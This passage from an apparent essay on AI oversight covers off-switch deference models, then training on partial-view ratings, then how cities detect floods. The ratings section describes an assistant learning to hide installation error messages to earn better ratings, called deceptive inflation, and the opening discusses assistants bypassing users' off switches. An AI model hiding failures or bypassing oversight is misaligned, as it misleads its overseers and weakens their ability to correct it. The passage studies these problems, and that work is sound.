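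The shared payoff is the most important assumption, because an off switch is most useful when the assistant's goal is wrong. In the first example, always waiting costs 3/4 on average. Suppose there is a probability m that the assistant has the wrong goal, and that it would then do 20 units of damage if it acted without asking. A rule of always waiting is better when

20m > (1 − m) × 3/4

This is true if m is more than about 3.6% (the damage figure is invented). Nobody can currently be that sure of an assistant's goals in every situation, so the example is a weak argument for letting real assistants bypass their users.

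*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025), a direct reply, proposes scoring deference separately and giving it more weight than the assistant's task. If the gaps between the weights are large enough, the assistant always waits, whatever either player knows. In the file example, always waiting would lower the payoff from 7/4 to 1 if the players couldn't talk. But Nayebi's assistant can send messages, which must be true. If it told the human which code it had, she could make the right choice every time and the payoff would be 2.

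Nayebi also proves that deference alone doesn't guarantee a good result. His guarantee that the human benefits holds only if she switches the assistant off whenever she should expect its action to be worse than stopping, and someone who no longer checks may not do this.

### Rating work that people can't see

People who rate an assistant's work often see only part of it. A ChatGPT user, for example, can give an answer a thumbs-up without seeing the web pages that the model read. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when a company trains a model on such ratings.

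Let o be what the rater observes, G(s) the true value of a course of events s, and B(s | o) the probability that the rater gives to s after observing o. The work then appears to be worth

Σ B(s | o) × G(s)

where the sum covers every course of events the rater considers possible. Training on the ratings favours work with a high apparent value, which may differ from its true value.

In one of their examples, an assistant installs software and can hide any error messages. Suppose, using invented values, that a visible failure is worth −5, a hidden failure −6, and not attempting the installation 0. A rater who sees no message about the installation assigns probability p to a hidden failure and 1 − p to no attempt, so she values the outcome at −6p on average. If p is 0.5, this is −3, so the hidden failure gets a better rating than the visible one and training rewards hiding errors. The assistant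 gains nothing by hiding them once p is above 5/6.

Too much suspicion causes the opposite problem. If the rater doubts that a silent installation worked, the assistant may learn to produce a long log she doesn't want to read to prove that it did.

Lang and colleagues call these failures deceptive inflation and overjustification. They prove that training on what looks best must produce at least one of the two if the behaviour that looks best is not actually the best. The proof assumes that ratings are unlimited, that raters tend to choose what they believe is better, and that the same events always look the same to the rater. Real ratings are messier, which could easily make the problem worse.

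One possible remedy is for training to account for what the rater could see. In four small simulated tests, ordinary training never found the best behaviour, while training with this adjustment found it in three, though the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck. Some information still can't be recovered. A successful installation looks the same to the rater whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, so no number of ratings can show how much the rater would object to suppressing them.

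*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) extends the idea by applying feedback to what the person believed had happened. If a rater wrongly thinks that a robot has grasped a ball, her approval should count in favour of grasping the ball, not of whatever the robot did. Likewise, if a user thanks an AI system for a clinic address that is out of date, the thanks should count in favour of giving the correct address. This work is theoretical so far, and to apply it a developer would need to know what each user believed.

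### Would more sensors or live search be enough?

Floods are a good test because cities already detect them in several ways. New York City's *Local flood report for Howard Beach-Lindenwood* (2023) says that street sensors there recorded 77 floods in about two years. The sensors detect floods only where the city has installed them, and they miss flooding indoors and in basements, which residents still have to report.

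Satellites cover far more ground than user reports, but cloud, low resolution and long gaps between images make it hard to map floods in cities (Mukherjee, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026, *Urban Flood Observations*). A satellite may pass after the water has drained away, too late to help drivers.

*Bayesian Modeling of Zero-Shot Classifications for Urban Flood Detection* (Franchi, Garg et al., 2025) used an image-reading model to look for water in street photographs, then estimated the flood risk in each area. In a test on 1.4 million images, this method found flooded areas that residents' reports, sensors and the city's maps of where stormwater collects had missed.

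A camera car can detect a flooded street only if it passes during the flood and its software recognises the water. In *LLM-Powered Flood Depth Estimation from Social Media Imagery* (2026), a general-purpose model missed about 26% of flooded scenes, although a version trained for the task did much better. Suppose a camera car visits a street once every three days and a flood lasts six hours. The car has about an 8% chance of passing during the flood and, with the general-purpose model, about a 6% chance of detecting it. If ten ordinary drivers pass in those six hours and each has a 5% chance of reporting the flood, there is a 40% chance of at least one report.

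If ten drivers passed a flood with cameras running the same model, and the model's mistakes were independent, at least one camera would almost certainly detect it. But the mistakes probably wouldn't be independent, since a model that misses a flood on a dark street once may miss it every time. Even so, cameras in ordinary cars could replace many reports of visible hazards on busy roads, though they would help much less on a lane that hardly anyone uses. A city that put new sensors where residents complain most would also repeat the inequalities in reporting.

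Live search still depends on somebody reporting a change, because it can find only what someone has already published. It could confirm Maduro's capture because journalists around the world were covering it. A clinic's move may not appear online until the clinic updates its website, and a fallen tree on a country lane may never appear.

Some useful reports also concern plans, which a camera can't capture. A photograph can show that a bridge is closed, but drivers will only know when it is due to reopen if the people repairing it tell someone.
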